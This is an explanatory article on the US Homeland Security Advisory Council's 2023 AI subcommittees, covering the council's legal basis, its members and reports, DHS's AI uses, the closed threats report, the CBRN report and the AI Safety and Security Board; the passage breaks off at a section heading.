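# The Homeland Security Advisory Council and its 2023 subcommittees on artificial intelligence

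## What the council is and why it was asked about AI in 2023

The Homeland Security Advisory Council (HSAC) is a group of outsiders who advise the US Secretary of Homeland Security. The Secretary runs the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), whose agencies cover borders, immigration, transport security, disaster response and civilian cybersecurity. The council's members include police chiefs, company executives, former officials and heads of non-profit groups. They study the Secretary's questions and vote on recommendations, which the Secretary may accept or ignore. In March 2023 Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas asked them how DHS could use artificial intelligence (AI) in its own work and how it should defend against adversaries' use of AI.

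### Origin and legal standing

Sources give two founding dates for the council because there were at first two councils. On 19 March 2002, before DHS existed, President George W. Bush created the President's Homeland Security Advisory Council to advise him on a national strategy against terrorism. His order, published in the Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents as *Executive Order 13260* (2002), allowed up to 21 members. The President appointed them, chose their chair and vice chair, and received their advice through his homeland security assistant.

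The council that examined AI advises the Secretary of Homeland Security instead. Executive Gov, a trade news site, dates its creation to the 2002 order, but the Federal Register's *Homeland Security Advisory Council* (2023), the official notice of its charter renewal, gives April 2003, shortly after the new department opened.

The Secretary's authority over the council comes from the Homeland Security Act of 2002, in a section now found in Title 6 of the U.S. Code. The Secretary may set up advisory committees, appoint their members and use their services as the Secretary thinks necessary. The council is officially a "discretionary" committee, and it exists because successive Secretaries have wanted it. Each committee lapses after two years unless the Secretary extends it in writing, which the Secretary may do any number of times, for up to two years each time. The charter that covered the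 AI work ran from 11 March 2023 to 11 March 2025.

The same section lets the Secretary exempt a committee from the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), the 1972 law on how outside advisers to the government meet and keep records, but the council's charter places it under FACA. Under that law, now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, agencies may use such committees "solely for advisory functions". Only the President or a federal officer can decide what action to take on a committee's recommendations, so even a unanimous council vote does not bind DHS.

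FACA also gives the government considerable control over how the committee operates. A designated federal employee must approve each agenda in advance and chair or attend each meeting, and can adjourn it in the public interest. In 2023 this official was Rebecca Sternhell of DHS's Office of Partnership and Engagement. The department therefore chooses the members, the questions and the meeting schedule. DHS describes the council's advice as "organizationally independent" and it is independent in that the members decide what to write.

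In return, each meeting must be open to the public, with advance notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. Interested people may attend, speak or file statements, subject to reasonable rules. The committee must keep detailed minutes, and the public may inspect its drafts and working papers unless an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act applies. The head of the agency can close all or part of a meeting only on a ground listed in federal open-meetings law, and must give the reasons in a written decision. A committee that has held a closed meeting must publish a summary of its activities at least once a year.

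### How the council makes a report

The round of reports just before the AI studies shows the full procedure. It began with a tasking, the Secretary's formal request for a study. On 16 October 2022, Mayorkas asked the council to form four subcommittees, on supply chains, intelligence sharing, open government and links with technology companies. DHS published the request in early November in a notice titled *Homeland Security Advisory Council* (2022). His questions were fairly detailed. For instance, he asked the intelligence group whether a system built for counterterrorism also worked for cyber threats and border security, and whether any laws needed to change.

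The subcommittees then had about five months to study their subjects and draft reports. The full council had to deliberate and vote on each draft at a public meeting before it could go to Secretary Mayorkas. On 21 February 2023, DHS announced the meeting in another notice titled *Homeland Security Advisory Council* (2023) and set it for 16 March, in a government building beside the White House. The agenda also included an update on how DHS was carrying out the council's earlier advice on customer experience. Under FACA, officials decide what to do with the council's advice.

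The timetable suggests that the subcommittees do most of the council's work. DHS allotted two and a half hours on 16 March for speeches by senior officials, the update, public comment, and discussion and votes on all four drafts. Even if the council had spent the whole meeting on the drafts, it would have had less than forty minutes for each.

The public also had little time to read the drafts. The council took up the report on DHS's own use of AI at its meeting on 14 September 2023. According to the Department of Homeland Security's notice, *Homeland Security Advisory Council* (2023), DHS would send the drafts to anyone who registered, but only after registration closed at 5 p.m. the day before. Written comments were due by the same hour, so people outside the department would receive the AI draft after the comment deadline and less than a day before the meeting began at 2 p.m. They could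 respond to the text before the vote only during the spoken comment period.

### Who sat on the council in 2023

The Secretary appoints the council's members and can also remove them. On 26 March 2021, early in his term, Mayorkas dismissed almost the whole council. HSToday's *Mayorkas Lets Go of Most of HSAC* put the number at 32. The three who stayed were the chair, William Bratton, a former New York City police commissioner; the vice chair, Karen Tandy, who had run the Drug Enforcement Administration; and the chair emeritus, William Webster, a former director of both the FBI and the CIA. According to CBS News' *DHS Secretary Mayorkas guts Homeland Security Advisory Council* (2021), the members who left included Ken Cuccinelli and Tom Homan, senior homeland security officials under President Trump, and Keith Alexander, a former head of the National Security Agency. They had been studying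 Chinese influence on American universities.

Mayorkas wrote to the members that he wanted a "new model" for the council. His critics did not dispute his right to make the change. Representative John Katko, the senior Republican on the House Homeland Security Committee, acknowledged that members "serve at the pleasure of the Secretary" in the committee's published statement, *Katko on the Disbanding of the Existing Homeland Security Advisory Council* (2021). He objected that the dismissals abandoned a bipartisan approach. Chad Wolf, a former acting Secretary, also accepted that a Secretary could reshape the council, but he objected to clearing it out and stopping work already under way. DHS used the same power again on 20 January 2025, when, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members* (2025), it ended every advisory committee membership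 in the department.

Mayorkas took nearly a year to fill the seats. On 17 March 2022 he named 33 new members, including Jamie Gorelick, a former deputy attorney general who had served on the 9/11 Commission. She became co-chair with Bratton, according to *Jamie Gorelick Appointed by DHS Secretary Mayorkas* (2022), an announcement by WilmerHale, the law firm where she was a partner. Tandy remained vice chair. The charter provided for a single chair until the council amended it that December to allow two co-chairs and a vice chair (Federal Register, 2022). The same amendment set terms of one to three years, so some of the March appointees may have left before the AI votes of 2023.

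The new council drew heavily on business executives and former senior officials. In *DHS relaunches independent council after ousting Trump-era officials last year*, CNN's Geneva Sands named the chief executives Mary Barra of General Motors, Scott Kirby of United Airlines and Hamdi Ulukaya of the yoghurt maker Chobani. The former officials included Michael Chertoff, Secretary of Homeland Security under President Bush, and Leon Panetta, a former Secretary of Defense. Lynda R. Williams, a past president of the National Organization of Black Law Enforcement Executives, represented policing alongside Bratton. Wendy Young of Kids in Need of Defense, which works with migrant children, and Tarika Barrett of Girls Who Code came from civil society. *DHS Announces New Homeland Security Council Members* (Leishman, 2022) also listed technology, energy, finance and venture capital among the sectors represented.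 A few members had served before, including Ali Soufan, a former FBI agent. Mayorkas had dismissed him in 2021, and ABC 17 News reported his return. The Department of Homeland Security planned to swear in one more member at the meeting of 14 September 2023.

People disagreed about whether such a group would tell the Secretary anything unwelcome. Mayorkas pointed to the cabinet members from both parties. David North of the Center for Immigration Studies, which favours lower immigration, thought that none of the 33 was likely to disagree with Mayorkas. North (2022) wrote in *Biden's Homeland Security Advisory Council* that such councils exist to advance an administration's goals and give senior officials a sounding board. He drew on his dealings with advisory committees in the 1960s, and his complaint is consistent with the law, which lets a Secretary choose his own advisers. But he was judging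 a list of names before the new council had met, so the council's reports are better evidence.

### The tasking of 27 March 2023

Eleven days after the March meeting, Mayorkas sent the council a new memorandum calling for six subcommittees on four subjects. DHS listed them on 4 April in another *Homeland Security Advisory Council* notice (2023). One would review the department's grants to states and cities, including how it weighs risk when awarding them. Another would review alternatives to detention, the programmes that supervise migrants outside custody. Two would look at DHS's workplaces and the skills of its staff, and the other two would deal with AI.

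Both AI questions came under the heading of developing the department's AI strategy. The Mission Focused Subcommittee was to study how DHS "can best use AI to advance critical missions", and the Threats and Defense Subcommittee was to study how the department should go about "building defenses to the nefarious use of AI in the control of an adversary". These instructions, at least as DHS published them, were much looser than the numbered questions of the previous October and gave the subcommittees much freedom to decide what to focus on.

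In its later report, *HSAC Artificial Intelligence Mission Focused Subcommittee Final Report* (2023), the first group described its brief as "mission enhancing use cases of AI" and gave transport security, the processing of migrants, supply chains and the interception of contraband as examples. In *Meeting; Homeland Security Advisory Council* (2023), DHS later described the second group's job as assessing how hostile forces could use AI systems and then recommending research strategies and defensive measures.

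DHS already had an AI strategy. It had issued one on 3 December 2020, in the last weeks of the Trump administration, and the Mission Focused Subcommittee took that document as part of its background. The Department of Homeland Security's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2020) set five goals:

- assess what AI could mean for homeland security
- invest in the department's AI capabilities
- reduce the risks from AI, both to the department and to the country
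- build an AI workforce
- improve public trust

The strategy acknowledged that DHS was already running AI systems "in the absence of a unified, enterprise-level strategic approach". It committed the department to producing a separate implementation plan with roles and timelines, reporting progress to the Secretary every year, and reviewing in 2024 whether the strategy needed updating.

The 2020 strategy also covered both halves of what Mayorkas would later ask. It called for DHS to find older systems that AI could improve and to counter AI-enabled computer intrusions, deepfakes (realistic fabricated images, audio or video) and misinformation campaigns. In 2023, Mayorkas was therefore asking outsiders to return to a subject that DHS had addressed a little over two years earlier. The scheduled review was still about a year away.

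The technology had changed, and above all, the public had become familiar with it. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and its sudden popularity sent officials around the world scrambling to work out its uses and dangers, as Reuters reported in *US Homeland security chief creating artificial intelligence task force*. Mayorkas gave much the same explanation in an April speech that the Council on Foreign Relations published as *Tackling an Evolving Threat Landscape* (2023). He said that six months earlier only a few people in Silicon Valley and the universities had talked to chatbots, and now about 100 million people a month did. He opened the speech with a chatbot's one-sentence summary of how threats to the country had changed in twenty years. He said AI's promise fascinated him, but he worried about its capacity for error and the harm it could do in an adversary's hands.

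He said he had asked the council for findings to guide both the department's use of AI and its defence against it. But he thought the pace of change required immediate action, and in the same speech he announced an internal AI Task Force to use AI for jobs such as screening cargo and detecting fentanyl. DHS had therefore begun to act on AI less than a month after asking the council for advice, and well before the council had any to give.

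The council's own deadline was mid to late summer 2023. According to the April notice, all six subcommittees would present their findings for a vote at a public meeting. The Mission Focused Subcommittee's draft was on the agenda for the open meeting on 14 September, but DHS scheduled the Threats and Defense draft for a closed session on 29 August.

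## The public report on using AI in the department's work

The council approved the Mission Focused Subcommittee's 21-page report on 14 September 2023. The subcommittee recommended that DHS set up a central AI office and make better use of the data its agencies already held. The full council added an amendment to keep people involved in decisions made with AI.

Bennet's *DHS Advisory Council Approves Recommendations on AI Use, Workforce Development, Grant Program* (2023) and Potomac Officers Club's *DHS Council Subcommittees Recommend Workforce, AI Process Improvements* (2023) summarised the recommendations in trade publications after the vote. Both drew on a DHS announcement from the day after the meeting, so they are not independent of each other. Each gave the AI report only a sentence or two, and the subcommittee probably offered more advice than they mention. Neither named the subcommittee's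 chairs, its members or the people it consulted, so it is hard to judge how much technical knowledge went into the recommendations.

### The uses in view

DHS was already pursuing the four uses of AI that the subcommittee gave as examples, in contraband, supply chains, transport security and migrant processing. Eric Hysen, the department's chief information officer, described them to a House subcommittee on the day the council met (*Testimony of Eric Hysen*, 2023). He said the department's public inventory listed 41 uses of AI.

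Hysen's main example of intercepting contraband came from San Ysidro in California, where more than 40,000 passenger vehicles a day enter from Mexico. Drivers usually send no information ahead, and a Customs and Border Protection (CBP) officer has less than a minute to assess each car. In one case, a machine learning model took under 1.4 seconds to find a suspicious pattern in a car's past crossings and alert the officer. The officer sent the car for a full inspection, which found more than 75 kilograms of narcotics. Hysen credited such alerts with 240 seizures so far that year. He did not say how many alerts had led to fruitless searches or how many smugglers the models had missed, so the models' accuracy can't be judged from that figure.

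CBP was installing more cargo scanners at the border, and Hysen said that having staff review every image would either slow trade dramatically or require a massive increase in hiring. He expected AI models to check the scans first and flag anomalies, so that staff could concentrate on riskier shipments. DHS also hoped to use AI to identify goods in supply chains that were made with forced labour.

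The Transportation Security Administration was using AI to check passengers' identities. At the Detroit and Atlanta airports, some passengers could pass through the checkpoint without showing a document. A camera photographed the passenger's face, and software compared the image with photographs the passenger had already given the government, such as those for a passport or visa. Passengers could choose to have an officer check their identity instead. The agency was also evaluating software to detect threats in scanned baggage.

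U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) handles most migrant processing, deciding applications for green cards, work permits and other benefits. Some of its AI tools address routine causes of delay, such as poor fingerprints. The FBI rejects these without disclosing its grading criteria, and the applicant then has to come back. DHS's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2025) estimates that even a simple model could catch 98% of the rejected sets while the applicant was still there. That might have saved 42,763 appointments in 2020, but staff would have had to retake prints at 11% of visits. Technicians had objected to an earlier quality check because it called for too many retakes, and USCIS stopped requiring those retakes.

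### A central AI office

The two press accounts describe the proposed office differently. Bennet wrote that it would be able to enforce policy, while Potomac Officers Club described an office to promote the use of AI inside the department. The difference may come only from paraphrasing the same announcement, but it matters because an office that promotes AI can share tools and train staff, while one that enforces policy can stop an agency from using a tool that breaks the rules. One office could do both, but staff whose success depends on spreading AI may be reluctant to block it. Neither account specifies where in the department the office would sit, who would lead it or what its budget would be.

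One argument for such an office is that DHS agencies do different work and often build their own software, so they can end up solving the same problem separately. The later DHS inventory lists three tools for analysing what people write in surveys, an overlap that a central office could have spotted. The department's human resources office used one on its quarterly staff survey, and USCIS had built another for its own staff survey. The procurement office's tool, since retired, relied on one person to run it on request.

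It could also have checked whether agencies followed common rules. Mayorkas had signed a department-wide AI policy in August 2023, but such a policy needs someone with the authority to enforce it.

The council's workforce subcommittee, whose report came up at the same meeting, found a similar problem. According to MeriTalk's *DHS Advisory Panel Urges More Investment in Telework Tech*, the subcommittee wanted DHS to adopt technology such as AI more cohesively. It also urged headquarters to give agencies incentives to work together and to discourage them from falling back on "past, provincial tendencies".

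A central office has drawbacks too. The fingerprint technicians objected partly because of complications with a contract, which officials at headquarters could easily have missed when judging the software. An office that had to approve every tool might also delay useful ones.

An earlier subcommittee of the council had proposed something similar for biometrics, the use of faces, fingerprints and other physical traits to identify people, in a report that the Department of Homeland Security lists under November 2020. Defense Daily's *Biometrics Need Elevated Oversight, Coordination At DHS, Panel Says* describes its proposal for a coordinating council, with the deputy secretary as chair and the department's agencies among its members. Through that body, the agencies would have jointly overseen their own projects. If Bennet's description is right, the AI subcommittee wanted a stronger body, an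 office that could make the agencies comply.

### Better use of the department's data

Bennet presented the data recommendation as part of the new office's job. The office would draw on DHS's data systems and "lakes" to make operations more efficient. A data lake is a large shared store of raw data from many sources, which analysts can later combine for purposes the original systems did not serve.

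Machine learning depends on such data because a model learns from past examples. The San Ysidro model could recognise an unusual pattern only because CBP had a record of earlier crossings. An agency may build a weaker model, or none at all, if another agency holds the examples it needs. In GovCIO Media's *AI Helps Identify Data Gaps, Improve Interoperability at DHS*, Ken Clark, chief data officer of Immigration and Customs Enforcement, called access to data "critical" for AI. He also sat on a data governance council with other DHS agencies, so some coordination already existed.

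However, putting data in one place does not make it usable. USCIS alone has separate systems for cases, appointments, background checks and enquiries, each with its own version of a person's details. The agency uses machine learning to work out which records belong to the same person. According to the DHS inventory, it can be hard to connect a green card application to the petition behind it, because the identifying number is sometimes missing and names and birth dates are less reliable. Combining records from several agencies would make these problems worse, and a wrong match could attach one person's history to someone else.

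Sharing also raises privacy questions, since people give information to an agency for a particular purpose. In GovCIO Media's *AI, Data Sharing Streamline Mission Delivery at DHS*, David Larrimore, then the department's chief technology officer, argued for sharing as the "new standard". He wanted agencies to routinely exchange applications, security data and good practice while respecting privacy, civil rights and each agency's mission. Those limits can conflict with the aim of sharing everything, and a central office would need to decide which data an AI project could use. The press accounts of the subcommittee's report do not describe how it would decide.

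### How one tool sorts immigration evidence

The Evidence Classifier, an AI tool at USCIS, can speed up a case without formally deciding it. Applicants send in supporting documents, which can run to hundreds of unlabelled pages. Officers used to scroll through them to find a single item, such as a birth certificate. In 2020 USCIS introduced the classifier, a machine learning model that labels pages containing the most common and important types of evidence, so officers can go directly to the page they need.

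The officer still decides the case. DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the USCIS Electronic Immigration System (USCIS ELIS)* (2024) covers the wider case system, from receiving a form through background checks and any interview to the final decision. The system produces a work permit or green card only if the officer approves the application. An officer must also review any case in which the automated checks find a criminal record or a possible security threat.

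But the software can influence the decision before the officer makes it. If it mislabels a page, the officer may overlook the document or ask the applicant to send it again. Cozen O'Connor's *Growing Use of Artificial Intelligence in U.S. Immigration Adjudications* (2026) says that the classifier determines which documents officers see, while DHS describes it only as labelling pages. This difference matters because an officer can search past a bad label but may never learn about a page that the software has left out.

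In its inventory, DHS credits the classifier with saving about 13,348 hours between 28 September 2021 and 20 May 2022. It calculated this figure by estimating that the tool had saved officers from scrolling through 24 million pages and assuming two seconds per page. DHS also credits the tool with raising the share of cases completed within 30 days from about 30% to 58%.

That second claim is harder to accept. The saving averages about 400 hours a week over those 33 weeks, which is the work of ten full-time employees. Finding documents sooner might shorten a case by more than the time saved on scrolling, but other changes at USCIS could also explain much of the improvement. The inventory includes no comparison with similar cases that officers handled without the tool.

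### The meeting of 14 September 2023

Mayorkas led the meeting, the council's fourth in person. Kristin Crowley, chief of the Los Angeles Fire Department, joined the council, an appointment that reflected growing concern about fires. DHS leaders reported on the department's response to earlier advice, including the recent creation of a customer experience directorate. Bennet reported that Mayorkas said the council's influence "can be felt across DHS", including in its work on AI. The council had only just approved its AI recommendations, so Mayorkas could not have been describing their results.

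According to the notice from the Department of Homeland Security, the council was due to vote on four drafts. Bennet and Potomac Officers Club report that it approved three, on AI, the workforce, and grants to states and cities. Neither account mentions the fourth, the review of alternatives to detention, so it is unclear whether the council postponed it, rejected it or never discussed it.

### The amendment on human involvement

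The council amended the AI report to maintain human involvement in AI decision-making, according to Potomac Officers Club. This is the clearest sign that the full council did more than endorse the subcommittee's draft. As reported, the amendment does not define "decision" or specify what the person involved must do.

Much of the AI that DHS was using already met the amendment's requirement, if the amendment asked only for a person to make the final decision. An officer at San Ysidro chose whether to search a car after the model raised an alert, and an officer at USCIS decided each application after the classifier labelled the evidence.

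A stricter version would cover the cases that software lets through. An officer can look at the scan of a flagged shipment and disagree with the model, but a shipment that isn't flagged may go ahead without anyone looking, even if the model has missed a weapon or drugs. Having people check those scans too would bring back the workload that Hysen wanted AI to remove. DHS could instead have staff check a random sample of the cleared shipments, which would measure the model's errors with less work. The amendment, as reported, does not specify which approach to use.

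It also does not specify how much time and information the person needs. The officer at San Ysidro had less than a minute with each car. If officers see only an alert without the reasons for it, they may tend to follow it, particularly when traffic is heavy. Their involvement is more meaningful if they are able to question the model's result and have time to.

Human review is not always more accurate, either. USCIS later introduced a tool to check whether photographs were good enough to print on work permits. In the privacy assessment, DHS noted that staff had sometimes accepted slightly blurred or badly lit photographs because they could not see the fault, and applicants then had to attend an appointment for a new one. But the software could reject acceptable photographs of people with facial paralysis or religious headwear. Those applicants could submit their photographs anyway, and staff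 would review them.

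## The closed report on hostile uses of AI

DHS scheduled the council's vote on the Threats and Defense Subcommittee's report for a closed meeting on 29 August 2023, about two weeks before the open meeting on the other AI report. Public accounts do not show what the subcommittee recommended or whether the council approved it. The following spring, DHS sent President Joe Biden a report on AI and weapons of mass destruction, which it later published, and set up a board to advise on AI in critical infrastructure such as power, water and transport. Both came from an order Biden had issued, and no official or press account of either mentions the council.

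### The session of 29 August 2023

In its notice of the meeting, the Department of Homeland Security repeated the subcommittee's two tasks, assessing hostile uses of AI and recommending research and defences, but did not specify any adversaries or uses. The subcommittee may well have covered the threats in the department's 2020 strategy, such as deepfakes, but the notice does not confirm this.

DHS scheduled an online meeting from 4 p.m. to 5 p.m. The subcommittee's leaders would brief the council, the members would deliberate and vote, and senior officials would speak before the end. An hour is short for a subject of this size, but it was probably more time than any one of the four drafts could get at the September meeting, which was to last two and a half hours and included other business.

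The public could send written comments until 25 August, ten days after the notice appeared in the Federal Register. But they could not see the draft, which DHS had marked "For Official Use Only" and "Law Enforcement Sensitive". DHS had originally planned a public vote.

The notice does not name the subcommittee's leaders or members, so outsiders can't tell from it whether any of them understood AI or had experience defending against attacks. The result of the vote is also unclear. The Department of Homeland Security left the report off its list of drafts for 14 September, and Bennet did not mention it in his account of that meeting. The council may have already approved the report in August, postponed the vote, or sent the draft back.

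### The legal grounds for closing it

Mayorkas relied on two grounds in federal open-meetings law, 5 U.S.C. 552b(c)(7) and (9)(B). The first protects law enforcement records compiled for investigations and any spoken information that would belong in such records. It applies only where disclosure would cause one of the harms listed in the law, such as exposing a confidential source or an investigative technique.

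The other ground lets an agency close a meeting if disclosure would "be likely to significantly frustrate" a proposed action, according to the copy of the law on Louisiana State University's Climate Change and Public Health Law Site. For example, if DHS planned to change how it screened for forged documents, forgers who heard about the change could adapt before it took effect. But an agency can't use this ground if it has already told the public what it proposes to do, or if the law requires it to do so before making a final decision.

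Neither ground requires the information to be classified. The law has a separate ground for national security secrets, which Mayorkas did not cite. The two markings on the draft are labels for sensitive but unclassified material, and they don't by themselves justify closing a meeting.

DHS explained only briefly why the grounds applied. It wrote that disclosure "could significantly frustrate implementation of proposed agency actions", a weaker claim than the "likely" in the law, and did not identify those actions. This explanation matches only the second ground. The only apparent support for the first is that the discussion would contain law enforcement information. If the subcommittee drew on investigative files, the first ground could cover the parts of the discussion based on them.

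The council held another closed session in December 2024, on threats and the department's operations after the election. DHS's *Notice of Meeting; Homeland Security Advisory Council* (2024) cited only the ground for closure that concerns proposed actions, and used the word "likely". The August 2023 notice may therefore have been loosely drafted, and its wording does not show that the 2023 closure was improper.

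### Whether the secrecy was justified

There is a good case for keeping parts of such a report secret. A study of how adversaries could use AI against the country may have to describe unfixed weaknesses. If the subcommittee had found, for example, that a synthetic voice could get past the identity checks on a government phone line, publishing that finding would help fraudsters until DHS replaced the checks. Companies and police forces may also be more willing to describe attacks on their systems if they know the details will stay private.

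The case for secrecy is much weaker for the members' names, the result of the vote and the general subjects of the recommendations. An adversary would learn little from a statement that the council had advised DHS to spend more on detecting deepfakes. DHS could have described the general findings in public and closed only the sensitive part of the meeting.

The secrecy also makes it hard to hold DHS to account. Independent researchers can't check whether the subcommittee exaggerated some threats or missed others. Security Magazine reported that the department's AI Task Force was responsible for reviewing the council's AI findings and implementing them "where appropriate", but the public can't tell which of the closed report's recommendations the task force adopted, if any.

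An advisory committee must keep minutes even when it meets in private. Under the United States Code's *Advisory committee procedures* (2022), the minutes must record who was present, what they discussed and what they concluded, and include copies of any reports the committee received or approved. The chair must certify that the minutes are accurate. If the session took place as planned and the council followed the law, the minutes should include the vote. The exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act would probably allow DHS to remove many operational details before releasing the minutes, but DHS would find it harder to justify withholding the result of a vote.

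### The public report on AI and weapons of mass destruction

DHS published far more about one danger, the use of AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 gave the Secretary of Homeland Security 180 days to evaluate this risk, with a particular focus on biological weapons, and to consider how AI could help counter it (Federal Register, 2023). The Secretary had to consult AI companies, academics, outside evaluators and the Department of Energy. The Secretary also had to send the President a report identifying the types of AI model that might pose a risk and recommending how to regulate or oversee them.

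DHS (2024) announced on 29 April 2024 that it had submitted the report. According to MeriTalk, the 24-page document became public only on 21 June. The department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office wrote it.

The office found that AI makes it easier to design new molecules, which could help someone plan a chemical or biological attack. But Axios' *DHS* reported that the office found some AI models used in chemistry and biology often failed or produced false results. The office expected these models to become more accurate with further development, and therefore more useful to both attackers and scientists. It also saw defensive uses for AI, such as spotting early signs of an attack or tracing a weapon to its source.

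Several of its recommendations concerned the data that models learn from. According to FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*, the office wanted criteria for keeping some sensitive data, including genetic sequences linked to a germ's ability to cause disease, out of public databases that AI could train on. A model not trained on such data should be less able to suggest how to make a germ more dangerous. The office also suggested checking the credentials of people who use high-risk scientific databases. These restrictions are difficult because researchers working on vaccines and treatments may need the same data.

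The office also proposed a standard framework under which outside experts would test models before release and developers would report hazards found afterwards. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots, the government would develop sets of questions and define which answers were "unacceptably dangerous". FedScoop found it unclear how this would work. The questions could point attackers towards useful information, so the government might have to keep some of them secret. The office recommended training on specific high-risk materials for testers who passed background checks or obtained security clearances.

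It also called for "granular release practices" for a model's source code and its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Developers could then release some parts of a model and hold back others, or give access only to certain users. The decision matters because people who download a model's weights can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take the weights back.

These proposals relied heavily on guidance and cooperation. Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the office, told FedScoop that the leading AI companies had promised to address such threats but were "not quite sure exactly how to do that job". The report acknowledged that the United States had no overarching law on AI research and development, but suggested that existing rules, including those on foreign investment, could fill some of the gap.

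The report makes it harder to argue that the whole subject of hostile AI was too sensitive to discuss in public. Weapons of mass destruction are among the most dangerous subjects the Threats and Defense Subcommittee could have considered, yet DHS published findings and recommendations on them within two months of finishing the work. The closed report may have contained more about police operations and specific weaknesses, but DHS could probably have released a summary of it.

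There is no evidence that the subcommittee's work shaped the CBRN report. DHS credited Biden's order in its April announcement, and so did Axios and MeriTalk. Mayorkas said the order had "accelerated our previous efforts to lead on AI", which could include the council's advice, but he did not mention that advice. The lack of credit is only weak evidence against a link, because DHS would have had little reason to cite a report it was keeping private.

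### The AI Safety and Security Board

Biden's order also directed the Secretary to create an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board. DHS announced the board on 26 April 2024 and named 22 members. SecurityInfoWatch's *New DHS Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board tags public/private sectors* (2024) lists all 22. Thirteen ran large companies. Ten of those were technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet and the chipmaker NVIDIA, and the other three were Delta Air Lines, Occidental Petroleum and the arms maker Northrop Grumman. The remaining members included the governor of Maryland, the mayor of Seattle, the President's science adviser, researchers and the heads of civil rights groups.

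The board was to advise only on AI in critical infrastructure, while the subcommittee could consider hostile uses of AI against any part of homeland security. Within its field, though, the board could also look at accidents and at how companies might use AI safely. It was to advise infrastructure operators and the public as well as the Secretary. DHS planned for it to meet in early May and then every quarter. Its initial aims were to recommend ways of adopting AI safely in essential services and to give officials, operators and AI companies a place to share information about security risks.

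The board's members also had more direct knowledge of AI than the council's. The order required the board to include AI experts, and several members ran companies building the most advanced models. The council's members were generalists by comparison. This may be one reason for creating a separate board, although DHS could have appointed AI experts to the council instead.

The Secretary had a larger role on the board than on the council, which had outside co-chairs. According to DHS's *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024), he would chair the board, choose its vice chair and lead its discussions, but could not vote. This gives the board a better chance of getting his attention, though an outside chair can more easily steer a discussion towards criticism of the department.

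The board was less open than the council. Mayorkas exempted it from FACA because of the "sensitive nature of the subject matter", so the council's rules on notice, public access and minutes did not apply to it. Biden's order had cited the section of the Homeland Security Act that permits such an exemption, but had not required Mayorkas to use it. The names of the board's members were public.

DHS set up the board through its Office of Partnership and Engagement, which also runs the council. In its announcement, DHS described the board as part of a wider effort that included the AI Task Force, a plan for the department's use of AI and a campaign to hire 50 experts, but did not mention the council's two AI reports.

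### The lack of open-source developers

Joseph Thacker, an AI engineer and security researcher at the software company AppOmni, welcomed the board as a place to share knowledge but objected to its membership. He pointed out in ITPro's *Concerns raised over lack of open source representation* that it had no representatives of the open-source AI community, which publishes models for others to use and modify. The board included the heads of companies that sell access to closed models. Thacker thought they had an incentive to recommend against open models "for 'safety reasons'" because this would help their businesses.

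His concern applies to a real policy choice, because the CBRN report had called for limits on how developers release model weights, which would fall mainly on developers who publish them. Closed-model companies might have sound safety reasons for supporting the limits, but they would also gain from weaker competition. A board without open-source developers would be less likely to hear about the drawbacks of such limits or whether less restrictive measures might work.

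Mayorkas did not answer this objection in the ITPro article. He said it was "very important" to include the main developers of AI because of their experience and their power over its future. This supports including companies such as OpenAI but doesn't explain the lack of open-source developers. The board could have up to 35 members besides the Secretary, so DHS had room for 13 more without removing anyone.

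It had less than nine months to add them. President Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes, and DHS ended all its advisory committee memberships the same day.

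## What DHS did with the advice, and what became of the council

After September 2023, DHS took several steps that resembled the council's public advice on AI, but no public account credits the council with any of them. DHS had started some of the work before the council voted, and Congress or the White House had asked for other parts. The council lost its members in January 2025. DHS appointed new ones that June, but there is no public sign that they have taken up the subject of AI.

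### The AI Task Force

Mayorkas created the AI Task Force in a memorandum of 20 April 2023. According to FEDagent's *DHS Launches Artificial Intelligence Task Force, New Efforts on China Security*, he chose two officials to lead it: Dimitri Kusnezov, the under secretary for science and technology, and Eric Hysen, the chief information officer. The task force would last a year, with a possible extension, and begin with four priorities:

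- screening cargo and identifying goods made with forced labour
- detecting fentanyl and the chemicals used to make it, and finding the networks that supply them
- identifying the victims and perpetrators of online child sexual abuse
- assessing how AI affects the security of critical infrastructure

The task force also had to review the council's AI recommendations but could reject them under the terms reported in Security Magazine's *New DHS task force will use AI to mitigate threats*. Hysen had a stake in that choice because he already oversaw the department's technology, and a new central AI office could have added to his powers or competed with them.

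The timetable gave the council little chance to influence the task force's first plan. The task force had to send Mayorkas a plan with milestones within 45 days, by early June, but the council's first vote on AI was not due until 29 August. After that plan, the task force had to send him a progress report every 60 days. According to FEDagent, these reports were to cover the four priorities. That may be one reason there is no public account of what the task force did with the council's advice.

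In a letter to Mayorkas published by the House Oversight Committee (2023), one of the committee's subcommittees worried that DHS's new task force would "further complicate" the government's already fragmented approach to AI. DHS's own approach was also fragmented, on a smaller scale, because by late April 2023 it had a 2020 strategy, the task force and two council subcommittees all covering AI.

### The announcements of 14 September 2023

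On the day of the council's public meeting, DHS announced two AI policies and named Hysen, who remained chief information officer, its first Chief AI Officer. In the new role, he was to promote AI innovation and safety within the department and advise Mayorkas.

One of the policies, Policy Statement 139-06, set general principles for buying and using AI. For example, it ruled out AI systems that support decisions based on "inappropriate consideration" of race, religion or disability. The other, Directive 026-11, dealt with face recognition. It required DHS to test all uses for unintended bias and have oversight offices review new ones, and it let US citizens opt out of certain uses outside law enforcement. It also prohibited officials from taking enforcement action based on face recognition alone.

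These policies were probably not responses to the council's report. Mayorkas had already signed 139-06 in August, and Congress had required it in the defence act for 2023, according to Hysen's testimony. DHS credited the task force with developing both policies and mentioned the council's AI studies without linking them to the policies.

The post of Chief AI Officer resembles the central office that the subcommittee proposed, but the announcement does not show whether either influenced the other. DHS had the subcommittee's draft before the meeting, so officials could have read it and acted early. The subcommittee could also have known that DHS was planning the post and based its proposal on that.

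### The roadmap, the pilots and the AI Corps

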